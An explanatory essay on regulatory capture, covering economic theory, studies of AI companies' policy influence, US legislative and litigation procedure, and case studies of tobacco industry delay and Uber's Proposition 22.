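# Regulatory capture and the use of AI in lobbying, litigation and legal strategy by frontier AI developers

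## What regulatory capture is and how it works

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from influence by the regulated industry. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain why agencies created to restrain railways, airlines or oil companies so often ended up serving them. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because governments have begun to write laws for frontier developers, the companies (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies lobby, as any large industry does, but they also own systems that can draft a bill, search a legislature's records or prepare a lawsuit. This raises the question of whether a developer could use such systems to write the rules meant for it, or to stall them until they no longer matter.

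The definition above follows *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of industry influence on American AI policy. It requires both that a policy is bad for the public and that the industry brought it about. It therefore excludes bad laws that no company asked for and good laws that companies helped to write. Regulators often need that help because AI companies hold much of the technical knowledge about AI.

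### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

The economic theory of capture goes back to *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public, arguing instead that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on its influence. Stigler listed four things industries seek from the state, which can tax and forbid as no private firm can: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices.

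One of Stigler's examples was the United States' limit on oil imports, which began in 1959 and gave refineries quotas of the cheaper foreign oil. By his figures, the scheme cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. The refiners preferred quotas because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it. Stigler argued more generally that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

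The oil figures help explain why voters put up with this. If, for illustration, the population is 200 million and a hundred refining companies share the $2.5 billion equally, the quota costs each person $25 a year and earns each company $25 million. Hardly anyone will study import policy to save $25, and one letter to a senator will not change the outcome anyway. But if a company spends $1 million on lobbyists and this raises the quota's chance of surviving the year by five percentage points, it can expect $1.25 million back. It comes out ahead even if the other ninety-nine contribute nothing. If 10,000 small firms shared the same money, each would gain $250,000. The same five percentage points would be worth only $12,500 to each firm, so none would pay for the lobbyists alone.

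The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when everyone in a group enjoys a benefit whether or not they contributed to it, each member is tempted to let others do the contributing, and that this temptation grows with the size of the group. According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, Stigler took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than a mass of consumers. Frontier AI development is a very compact industry, while bad rules for it would harm almost everyone.

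The evidence for the theory is mixed. Large statistical studies of lobbying find a weaker link between spending and success than the theory suggests, and Stigler's own tests gave uneven results. State limits on truck weights in the early 1930s fitted his account, as they were tighter where railways relied on short hauls, the traffic that trucks could most easily take. He acknowledged that his figures on occupational licensing fitted poorly. He also accepted that an industry never gets quite what a cartel would choose, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent.

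Sam Peltzman, a Chicago colleague of Stigler's, brought voters back into the theory. In his 1976 model, a politician wants support from both the industry and consumers. Letting the regulated price rise gains support from the industry and loses it among consumers, so the politician raises the price only until the next increase would lose as much support as it gains. This point is always below the price a monopolist would pick. Profits peak at the monopoly price, so a slight cut from there barely reduces them, while consumers still notice it. The industry therefore gets part of what it wants, and how much it gets depends on how much voters notice. Peltzman kept to this milder view in later work, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes as "less absolutist" than Stigler's.

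### Too much regulation, or too little

In Stigler's account, a captured rule is too strict on outsiders. Even a worthwhile rule can have this effect. Conversable Economist reports two of Peltzman's examples. One is the American requirement that new drugs be proven safe and effective, which a large established firm can afford far more easily than a small innovator. The other is the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the business. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) extends the argument to AI. It argues that statutes written for one technology tend to protect the companies already in it, and that legislators would do better to rely on the old general law of contract, injury and fraud.

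Industries also capture regulation by weakening or preventing it. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro treats the 2010 explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig as a case where the government plainly failed to protect the public while the regulated companies had considerable influence. The problem there was too little regulation of the companies' risks, rather than rules that kept out new competitors.

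Both versions matter for AI. A developer can be accused of capture whether it asks Congress for a licensing system or blocks a licensing bill, so the accusation is easy to make. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere, particularly when companies accuse others of capture in ways that serve their own interests. Most of the experts they interviewed worried about rules that were too weak or absent, and only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One of those three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful, but that has changed since early 2024.

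According to a former congressional staffer, a large company may want the law to require what it already does. Such a law forces competitors to catch up without raising the company's own costs, and the public gets a rule that doesn't change the leading company's practices.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers see capture wherever regulation disappoints them. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission enforcing the act satisfied the popular clamour for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to share the railways' views as it grew older. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that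 the commission was captured. Carpenter and Moss answer that it contains a prediction by an interested party, which is not direct evidence of what the commission later did.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards that of the industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of their book, says this sets a high bar. An accuser must state what the public interest required, precisely enough that evidence could prove the statement wrong. Carpenter and Moss call this a defeasible model of the public interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended to change the policy and acted to do so, and that its actions caused the policy to shift in its favour.

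Most accusations of capture fail to show that industry influence caused the policy. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, notes that generations of research have found that policy correlates with what industry wants, but that few of these studies could rule out other explanations. Legislators may have represented their constituents, an agency may have had good reasons to weigh one kind of firm differently from another, or the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing. For example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust in textile mills once they complied, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also last because the public likes it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

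Capture also comes in degrees. In the weak form, industry influence makes a regulation worse, but the public is still better off than without it. In the strong form, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. Carpenter and Moss think the strong form is rarer than the literature implies, and they object to treating every suspicion of capture as a case for deregulation.

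With AI, the first step of the test is already difficult because people disagree about what regulation should achieve. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named fourteen distinct goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm had wide support, in 15 of 17 interviews. Someone who ranks innovation first and someone who ranks safety first can therefore disagree about whether the public lost anything when the same bill fails.

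### The channels AI companies use

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Each interviewee saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

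The first group in the table is personal engagement, which covers meetings, dinners, briefings, and procedural delay. Advocacy of this kind came up in 13 interviews. One expert said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because a refusal looks like a snub. Another group is incentives, chiefly donations and the "revolving door" through which officials take jobs in the industry and industry staff take jobs in government. Four experts thought donations were important at the time. Several expected more movement between industry and government once there were rules to interpret, because the people who wrote the first ones would be in demand.

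Agenda-setting, which means controlling information by deciding what the debate is about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than anything else. Interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would cause the United States to lose a race with China, or moving the discussion into technical detail, where the companies knew more than anyone else in the room. Voluntary safety commitments could have a similar effect by becoming the template for later law. Information management came up in nine interviews, with examples such as OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Information overload, which means giving officials more material than they can read, came up in only one, with the many industry comments on a federal AI risk framework as a possible example.

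Cultural influence is less visible. In seven interviews, experts described the role of status, saying that politicians like to be seen with a famous chief executive and that people who build AI can dismiss outside critics as not understanding it. Through the remaining routes, companies influence policy indirectly, through other people. Ten interviews covered academia, where researchers depend on companies for money and computing power, and seven covered the media. A company can use these routes without changing anyone's mind because, as the former staffer put it, it can find and support people who sincerely hold convenient views.

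Despite all this, most interviewees did not believe that capture had already happened in American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Their view deserves some weight because they were outside the companies and often critical of them. But the finding is early, since almost no AI-specific law existed to capture at the start of 2024. The sample was also small and not random, and the counts show what experts thought worth mentioning, not what worked.

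*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, used a different method and reached a much harsher conclusion. The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article. The team recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms, and the most frequent categories were shaping public debate and evading existing law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The paper concludes that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency.

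The count alone does not support that conclusion. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. The pairs later settled their differences, but the count still depends a good deal on judgement. It also depends on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles and 3 per cent of those from Reuters. An "instance" need not involve any change in policy. An executive who complains publicly of unfair rules counts as one, and so does a company that ignores copyright law. Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, neither is capture unless a worse policy follows. Birhane and colleagues provide a well-documented catalogue of attempts that reached the news, but they say themselves that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

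### Salience and quiet politics

Much industry influence never reaches the news, and one theory holds that it works best on issues with low salience, meaning those the public pays little attention to. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which mattered greatly to company managers but interested almost no voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper argues that politicians gain no votes by mastering a dull technical subject, so they defer to the people who know it, while journalists repeat the industry's description of the problem because they have no other. Once the public starts to care, as it did about executive pay, expertise and access count for less because politicians can lose votes by giving way to industry.

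This fits the older theory. Stigler wrote that the political process filters out weak preferences, and that it would filter out fewer of them if citizens could inform themselves more easily. Salience makes that somewhat easier. This suggests looking for capture in AI more in the definitions, exemptions and technical standards settled after a famous bill than in the headline vote on it. A company can try to keep an issue quiet, but it may fail, and a campaign expensive enough to be noticed may alert the voters it was supposed to get around.

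### How a bill, an agency rule and a lawsuit proceed

In the United States, a company can block a bill more easily than it can get one passed, because passage requires agreement at every stage, while one friendly committee chair or one veto can stall a bill. A federal bill normally goes first to a committee, where most bills die. The House of Representatives and the Senate must then pass it in identical words, and a minority of senators can usually block it unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. The president can veto the bill, and only a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override the veto. Most states follow a similar process, with a governor in place of the president.

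Federal law can also override state law through preemption, the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher government's. Congress can preempt state law expressly, and courts sometimes infer preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one or where Congress has left the states no room to legislate. This matters to a company that faces many state legislatures, because a single weak federal statute could cancel a number of strong state ones.

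Statutes often leave the details to an agency. A US agency fills them in through rulemaking, in which it proposes a binding rule, takes public comments and issues the final text. It must respond to significant comments and give its reasons, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasoning is poor. Companies have the staff to comment at length and the money to sue afterwards. Dickinson writes that the procedure has become so burdensome that agencies increasingly avoid it and issue informal guidance instead, which is quicker but less open to public scrutiny.

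A company that fails to stop a law in the legislature can still challenge it in court. Typically the company, or a trade association acting on its behalf, sues the official who would enforce the law and argues that the law violates the constitution, for instance its protection of free speech. A full judgment can take years, so the challenger usually asks at the outset for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a law or action while the lawsuit about it is decided. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that no later judgment could repair, how the hardship to each side compares, and what the public interest requires. If the judge grants the order, the state can appeal, but the law stays suspended during the appeal unless a higher court intervenes.

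## Tobacco: four decades of delay and how it ended

Outsiders usually find it hard to prove that a company meant to shape policy in its favor, but lawsuits in the 1990s forced the cigarette makers to hand over about 35 million pages of internal papers. The papers record what the companies knew about smoking and how they kept governments and juries from acting on it. The American public began to hear in the early 1950s that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The companies did not reach their national settlement with the states until 1998, and Congress gave no agency authority over cigarette manufacturing until 2009.

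### Funding research to keep the question open

Strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950, and *Reader's Digest* reported the link to a mass readership in 1952. In 1954 the heads of the largest cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it. The industry could fund researchers who doubted the link, and as long as some scientists doubted it, companies could tell smokers the matter was unsettled.

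There was much less doubt inside the companies. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes a 1953 survey by Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, who concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, toured the American industry and reported that all but one of the people they met accepted that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues were not neutral, since they represented Minnesota against the industry, but they quote the companies' own documents.

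In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the government's racketeering case against the industry, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies began a joint campaign of false denial in the 1950s. She also found that their executives and lawyers directed part of the shared research, including work to develop witnesses for trials. But she dated the scientific consensus only to 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so some of the first decade's delay might have happened without the campaign.

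The industry used similar methods against agencies. While the Environmental Protection Agency assessed the risks of second-hand smoke, Philip Morris pursued what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy, with help from Congressman Thomas Bliley. Landman and Glantz (2009) write that this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. In Britain, companies offered voluntary codes on marketing and labelling. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document which showed that the companies knew the codes didn't work and valued them for heading off binding rules and keeping access to ministers.

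### Making lawsuits unaffordable

Scientific doubt was also useful in court. In 1960, seven years after Teague's survey entered R.J. Reynolds's files, a jury rejected a claim against the company by a smoker named Lartigue. The trial judge later wrote that the jurors had decided Lartigue had not proved smoking caused the cancer.

*Tobacco Litigation Trials* reports that between 300 and 800 people sued the tobacco companies from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, and that fewer than 30 of the suits reached trial. *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States* finds only one verdict for a plaintiff before 1994, in the Cipollone case. An appeals court reversed it and the family's lawyers dropped the case because they could not afford to go on, so the industry paid smokers nothing in four decades of litigation.

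The companies never settled, and they made every case as expensive as possible. They resisted each request for documents until a judge ordered them to comply, then obtained confidentiality orders so that the next plaintiff's lawyer had to start again. They questioned plaintiffs at length about their whole lives and took dozens of depositions (sworn interviews before trial) from minor witnesses around the country. In a 1988 memo, J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, paraphrased General Patton to explain that the company had won by "making that other son of a bitch spend all his" money.

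Such spending makes sense for a company that expects thousands of claims, even if it looks irrational in any one case. Suppose a smoker's claim is worth $500,000 and the company spends $5 million to defeat it. If this deters ten similar claims that would have succeeded, the company saves more than it spent. The smoker's lawyer, who typically worked for a share of the award, could recover costs only from that one claim.

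The industry even used regulation as a legal defence. After Congress required warning labels on cigarette packs in 1965, the companies argued that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk, while still denying that the risk had been proved. In many courts, a smoker's acceptance of the risk barred any award of damages (Miura, Daynard and Samet, 2006, *The role of litigation in tobacco control*).

### Weak state laws that blocked stronger local ones

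By the 1980s cities and counties were restricting smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The industry found local councils hard to influence and state legislatures much easier, so it lobbied states to preempt local rules. AI companies have since asked Congress to preempt state laws. A typical tobacco bill combined a weak statewide smoking rule, full of exemptions, with a ban on stricter local rules. Such bills often appeared soon after the first local ordinance in a state. In public, usually through third parties, the industry argued that businesses needed a level playing field. In internal papers, it worried instead that strong smoking restrictions would make smoking less acceptable and reduce sales.

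*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) dates the first state tobacco preemption law to 1985, though Michigan seems to have had a narrower one, for restaurants, slightly earlier. The paper counts 33 states with some form of tobacco preemption between 1999 and 2021.

*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that 18 states preempted local rules on smoking in workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2001, and that half of these laws had been in force for more than ten years. Preempting states had 34.8 local smoking ordinances on average, compared with 80.8 in the other states. The difference was not statistically significant because the numbers varied so much from state to state, and a state friendly to tobacco might have had few local ordinances even without preemption.

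Repeals of preemption provide better evidence because they allow a comparison within the same state. Chakraborty and colleagues found that two Illinois localities passed smoke-free workplace laws while the state preempted them, and 27 did so after it stopped. In Louisiana, none did so before repeal and 21 did afterward. Public opinion may also have been shifting in these states, so repeal may not explain the whole rise, but there was clearly local demand for these laws. Delaware was the first state to repeal preemption, in 2002. At the end of 2011, twelve states still preempted local rules in at least one major setting.

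### What broke the strategy

The companies' defence in court depended on secrecy, which they lost in 1994. In February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and ABC News disclosed that manufacturers were controlling nicotine levels in cigarettes. The same year Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of that company's documents. In a 1963 note among the company's papers, its general counsel called nicotine addictive and described the business as selling it. Once jurors had read the note, it was hard for a company to argue that smokers were free to choose. In 1996 a Florida jury found for a smoker named Carter, the first plaintiff to win with the new evidence, and the verdict stood on final appeal.

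Other plaintiffs also learned from the leak what to look for. Many observers thought there was little left to find. Minnesota sued in August 1994, and the companies offered it only what they had already produced elsewhere, an offer the state refused. The companies' lawyers then claimed not to understand terms such as "addictive" and "smoking and health", and fought for sixteen months over the companies' indexes of their own files. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages before 1994, now produced more than four million. To obtain papers the companies had routed through their lawyers, Minnesota relied on a rule that lawyer-client confidentiality does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. The judge agreed that the rule applied, and in 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to suspend an order to release tens of thousands of these documents. Congressman Bliley, who had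 helped delay the federal study of second-hand smoke, published some 39,000 of the Minnesota papers.

States also began to sue, starting with Mississippi in May 1994, and most others followed. They sought to recover the money they had spent through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, on treating illnesses caused by smoking. The argument about personal choice was much weaker against the states than against injured smokers, because the states had never chosen to smoke.

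The new theory also made causation easier to prove. Miura and colleagues give the standard formula for the share of smokers' cases of a disease that is attributable to smoking: (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk. For lung cancer RR is about 20, so the share is 95 per cent. For an illness where RR is only 1.5, the share is a third. One smoker with that illness would probably lose, because a court asks whether smoking more likely than not caused that person's illness. A state that paid to treat thousands of smokers with it could claim about a third of the cost. The states also worked together and hired well-financed private lawyers, whom the companies could not exhaust.

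The industry's third setback came in March 1997, when Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, settled with more than twenty attorneys general. It admitted that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had aimed its marketing at children. Its chief executive then testified to the first two points. Liggett had much to gain from escaping the lawsuits and only a small market share to lose. The other manufacturers' shared denial had worked only while every company kept to it. Their witnesses now had to contradict another cigarette maker as well as the Surgeon General.

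### From settlement to regulation

Three months later the remaining companies and the states agreed on a national deal that needed an act of Congress. The resulting bill would have given the FDA broad powers over tobacco and provided $2.5 billion a year for prevention. According to the US health department's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, companies would also have faced penalties of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. As senators raised the amount companies would have to pay, the industry turned against the bill, and it failed in 1998.

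The Master Settlement Agreement, which four companies and 46 states signed that November, contained none of those provisions. The companies promised $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on marketing, particularly to young people. The other four states had settled separately, Minnesota for about $6.1 billion.

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. Even with a well-funded plaintiff, the case took eleven years. The trial began in 2004, judgment came in August 2006 and the appeals ended in 2010, according to the timeline in the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. Judge Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for decades, and she banned labels such as "light" and "low tar". An appeals court had already ruled that the racketeering law did not allow her to take their past profits. FindLaw's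 *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* reports that the companies' shares reached new highs after Kessler's decision. She also ordered corrective statements in newspapers and on television, but these did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, but the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that power. Congress granted it in 2009, using language from the failed 1998 bill, whose defeat had delayed regulation by another eleven years.

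### Whether the delay paid

The tobacco industry eventually lost its reputation and its immunity in court, which might discourage imitators. Plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases that reached a verdict between 1995 and 2005, but by then only seven had collected money, $115 million in all.

The evidence that the settlement was a financial defeat for the tobacco companies is weak. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, conclude that the agreement did the companies "no major harm". Each company's annual payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells, so they work like a sales tax that it can pass on to customers. In 1999 the state settlements cost about 40 cents a pack. The average price rose by 73 cents, or 64 cents after coupons and promotions. Americans bought 408 billion cigarettes in 1999, down from 452 billion the year before,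 but revenue rose and profits recovered to the level of the mid-1990s.

Investors also did well. An investment of $100 in tobacco shares at the start of 1999 was worth $162 by the end of 2002, while the same amount in the S&P 500 was worth $73. The gap partly reflects a general fall in the stock market and relief that the state lawsuits were over, and Sloan and colleagues accept that the shares might have risen further without any lawsuits. From 1990 to 2002, Liggett's parent company gave the best return of the five companies they studied, so defecting does not seem to have hurt it.

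The settlement also gave the companies that signed it some protection from competition. Manufacturers that stayed out had to put money in escrow against future lawsuits, which made it harder for them to undercut the signatories. Fowler and Ford (2004), in *Has a quarter-trillion-dollar settlement helped the tobacco industry?*, find pricing consistent with greater market power for the four original signatories. Their market share still fell, so the protection was incomplete.

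The delay was worth a great deal of money. A company that owes a dollar in 1958 but can pay it in 1998 without interest needs to set aside only 14 cents at a 5 per cent return. The industry also kept four decades of profits, many of them from people who started smoking while it denied the danger.

The settlement led to higher prices, which reduced smoking, but it paid nothing to people who were already ill. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* puts premature deaths from tobacco in the United States at 443,000 a year. Many of those people would have smoked whatever the companies said, and nobody knows exactly how many would not have. If the industry's campaign accounted for only one in a hundred of these deaths, it accounted for more than 4,000 a year.

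## Uber and Proposition 22: a firm that wrote its own labour law

Unlike the cigarette makers, who defended a trade that had been legal for generations, Uber, founded in 2009, entered one that the taxi laws of most American cities arguably forbade, and it counted on changing those laws once it had customers. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) named this practice and defined it as starting a business whose plan depends to a significant degree on changing the law. The definition applies to a line of business rather than a whole company. Google's search engine was plainly legal, for example, but its self-driving cars needed states to allow them on public roads. The change also need not be written into law, since a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule is worth as much to the company as repeal.

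### Ask forgiveness, grow, mobilise

Barry and Pollman, both law professors, describe three tactics that set these companies apart from ordinary lobbyists. The companies start by operating in a legal grey area or in breach of the law. If the business model is new, a company can argue that legislators cannot have had it in mind when they wrote the rule. Next, the companies try to become "too big to ban" before regulators react. If an official does act, they mobilise their users as a political force.

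Uber used its app to fight regulation in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap the growth of ride-hailing. It added a "de Blasio" button that showed riders a 25-minute wait for a car and led them to a petition. It also offered free rides to a protest at City Hall. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. But in 2018 the city council froze new licences for ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers.

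Uber wanted as much attention as possible because it expected the public to take its side. This is the reverse of the quiet politics that Culpepper studied, in which managers win because voters are not paying attention. Barry and Pollman see some good in Uber's approach. Limits on taxi licences are a textbook case of a rule that enriches a few owners at a small cost to everyone else, and a company like Uber can organise the many people who lose out. But they add that such companies use this power for their own profit, which may or may not be good for society.

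According to Barry and Pollman, the strategy's chances of success depend mainly on the nature of the business, the nature of the law in its way, and the company's stage and status. Uber was well placed on all three. Its riders used the app often and would have noticed at once if it disappeared. Taxi rules were mostly local, so Uber could win one city at a time and treat fines as a cost of expansion. As a start-up, it had no older, profitable business to put at risk.

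### From *Dynamex* to the ballot

Labour law was a more expensive problem for Uber than taxi law. Uber treated its drivers as independent contractors, who in California have no right to the minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance or workers' compensation (insurance for injuries at work). In April 2018 the California Supreme Court made this classification much harder to defend in *Dynamex*, a case about a delivery company. Under the court's "ABC test", a worker is an employee under the state's wage orders unless the company proves that (A) it does not control how the worker does the job, (B) the work falls outside the company's usual business, and (C) the worker has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Part B was the hardest for Uber to meet, because its usual business appeared to be giving people rides.

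The legislature wrote the test into statute and extended it in AB 5, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2019. Doctors, lawyers and many other professions obtained exemptions, but Uber and Lyft lobbied for one and failed. Uber then announced that it would not reclassify its drivers, arguing that its usual business was running a technology platform. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash also committed $90 million to a ballot initiative, a law proposed by petition and adopted directly by voters.

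In May 2020 California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for violating AB 5. On 10 August a San Francisco judge granted a preliminary injunction requiring both companies to treat their drivers as employees, and gave them ten days to appeal. Both said they could not reorganise that quickly and would have to suspend service throughout the state. On 20 August, hours before Lyft planned to shut down, an appeals court put the order on hold. The appeals court upheld the injunction in October, but its timetable kept the order from taking effect before the November election. By then Uber had lost in the legislature and in two courts, but it had not had to reclassify its drivers.

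The initiative, Proposition 22, was the most expensive in the state's history at the time. techyes' *Prop 22 california uber lyft ballot measure result* (2020), a reposted news report, puts the campaign for it at $200 million and says that the labour groups opposing it raised a tenth as much. Other totals run as high as $224 million. Uber also campaigned through its own app, a channel its opponents could not have bought. The app showed riders warnings of higher fares and longer waits, and showed drivers appeals to support the measure. About 58 per cent of voters approved it.

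Uber's shares rose about 14 per cent the next day, adding roughly $9 billion to its market value. Some of that gain reflected a general rise in share prices after the election, but the S&P 500 rose only about 2 per cent. Even if only half of Uber's gain came from the vote, that half was more than twenty times what all the companies together had spent.

### What the text gave and what it locked in

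Proposition 22 declared app-based drivers independent contractors, provided that the company did not set their hours, require them to accept particular trips or stop them from working for competitors. Companies had to guarantee drivers 120 per cent of the minimum wage for "engaged time", which runs from accepting a trip to completing it, plus 30 cents for each engaged mile. Drivers who averaged at least 15 engaged hours a week could get a contribution towards health insurance, and all drivers got accident insurance. They did not get overtime, paid sick leave, unemployment insurance or the state's workers' compensation.

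The wage guarantee depends heavily on how engaged time is defined. In 2021 California's minimum wage for large employers was $14 an hour, so the guaranteed rate was $16.80. A driver who was logged in for an hour, spent 40 minutes on trips and covered 15 miles with passengers or on the way to them was guaranteed $11.20 for the time and $4.50 for the miles. The total was $15.70, from which the driver had to pay for fuel, insurance and wear. An employee would have been entitled to $14 for the hour, assuming that waiting counted as work, plus reimbursement of driving costs. Many drivers earned more than the guarantee, and many valued the freedom to choose their hours, which Uber said it could not offer to employees.

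Proposition 22 was also very hard to change. California's legislature can amend a law adopted by voters only if that law permits it. Proposition 22 permitted only amendments that furthered its purpose and passed each chamber by a seven-eighths majority, or 35 of 40 senators and 70 of 80 assembly members. Six senators could therefore block any amendment. The measure also classed any future law on collective bargaining for drivers as an amendment, and it barred cities from setting their own rules on drivers' pay and benefits.

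It is debatable whether this was regulatory capture. The companies plainly caused the policy, which people alleging capture usually cannot prove. But a clear majority voted for it, and riders had good reason to want cheap, available cars. Drivers, who bore most of the cost, were a small share of the electorate. The amendment rule is harder to defend than the rest, because it would have kept the companies' terms in place even if voters later elected a legislature that wanted to change them.

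### *Castellanos v. State*

In January 2021 the driver Hector Castellanos, several others and the Service Employees International Union asked the California Supreme Court to strike down Proposition 22. The court declined to take the case directly, so they refiled in a trial court. Their main argument relied on a clause in the state constitution that gives the legislature "plenary power", unlimited by any other provision, to create a system of workers' compensation. Proposition 22 took drivers out of that system and prevented the legislature from putting them back by an ordinary vote. They argued that only a constitutional amendment could do this, and Proposition 22 was a statute.

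A trial judge agreed in August 2021 and held the whole measure invalid, but it stayed in force during the appeal. In March 2023 an appeals court reversed most of the decision but removed the provision that classed collective bargaining laws as amendments. The court reasoned that an initiative may limit amendments on its own subject but cannot decide in advance that laws on other subjects count as amendments.

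In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the drivers' status as contractors. It held that voters share the legislature's broad power over workers' compensation when they legislate by initiative. It left for a future case whether the legislature could give drivers workers' compensation by an ordinary majority despite the seven-eighths rule, since the legislature had not passed such a law. Uber operated under its own rules throughout the three and a half years of litigation.

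### Where Uber lost or had to bargain

Uber was much less successful elsewhere. In 2014 it launched a service in the Netherlands that used drivers without taxi licences, and it pressed for a change in the taxi law. In December of that year a court upheld the ban on the service. The government kept the licence requirement, and Uber closed the service in November 2015. Dutch taxi law was national, so Uber could not win one local area at a time as it had in the United States.

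Money and an app do not guarantee victory in a popular vote, as Uber and Lyft found in Austin, Texas. The city required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks, and the two companies forced a referendum on the rule in May 2016. They spent more than $8 million, far more than their opponents, and lost by 56 per cent to 44. Both then left the city and returned a year later, after the Texas legislature had replaced local rules with a weaker statewide one. The cigarette makers had likewise turned to state preemption when they could not win over city councils.

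London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, partly because of how the company reported serious criminal offences. More than 800,000 people signed a petition supporting Uber, but the authority did not reverse its decision, and Uber had to change its practices before a court gave it a short licence the next year. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category between employee and contractor, with rights to the minimum wage and holiday pay. Uber reclassified about 70,000 British drivers within a month and kept operating, which casts some doubt on its earlier warnings that it could not operate under such obligations.

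Massachusetts also allows ballot initiatives, but its highest court kept the companies' measure off the 2022 ballot. The measure combined drivers' status with a limit on the companies' liability to people injured in accidents, and the state constitution does not allow unrelated subjects in one initiative. In 2024 Uber and Lyft settled a lawsuit by the attorney general for $175 million. They agreed to pay drivers $32.50 for each hour of engaged time and dropped a new initiative, and the drivers remained contractors. That November, voters gave the drivers the right to unionise.

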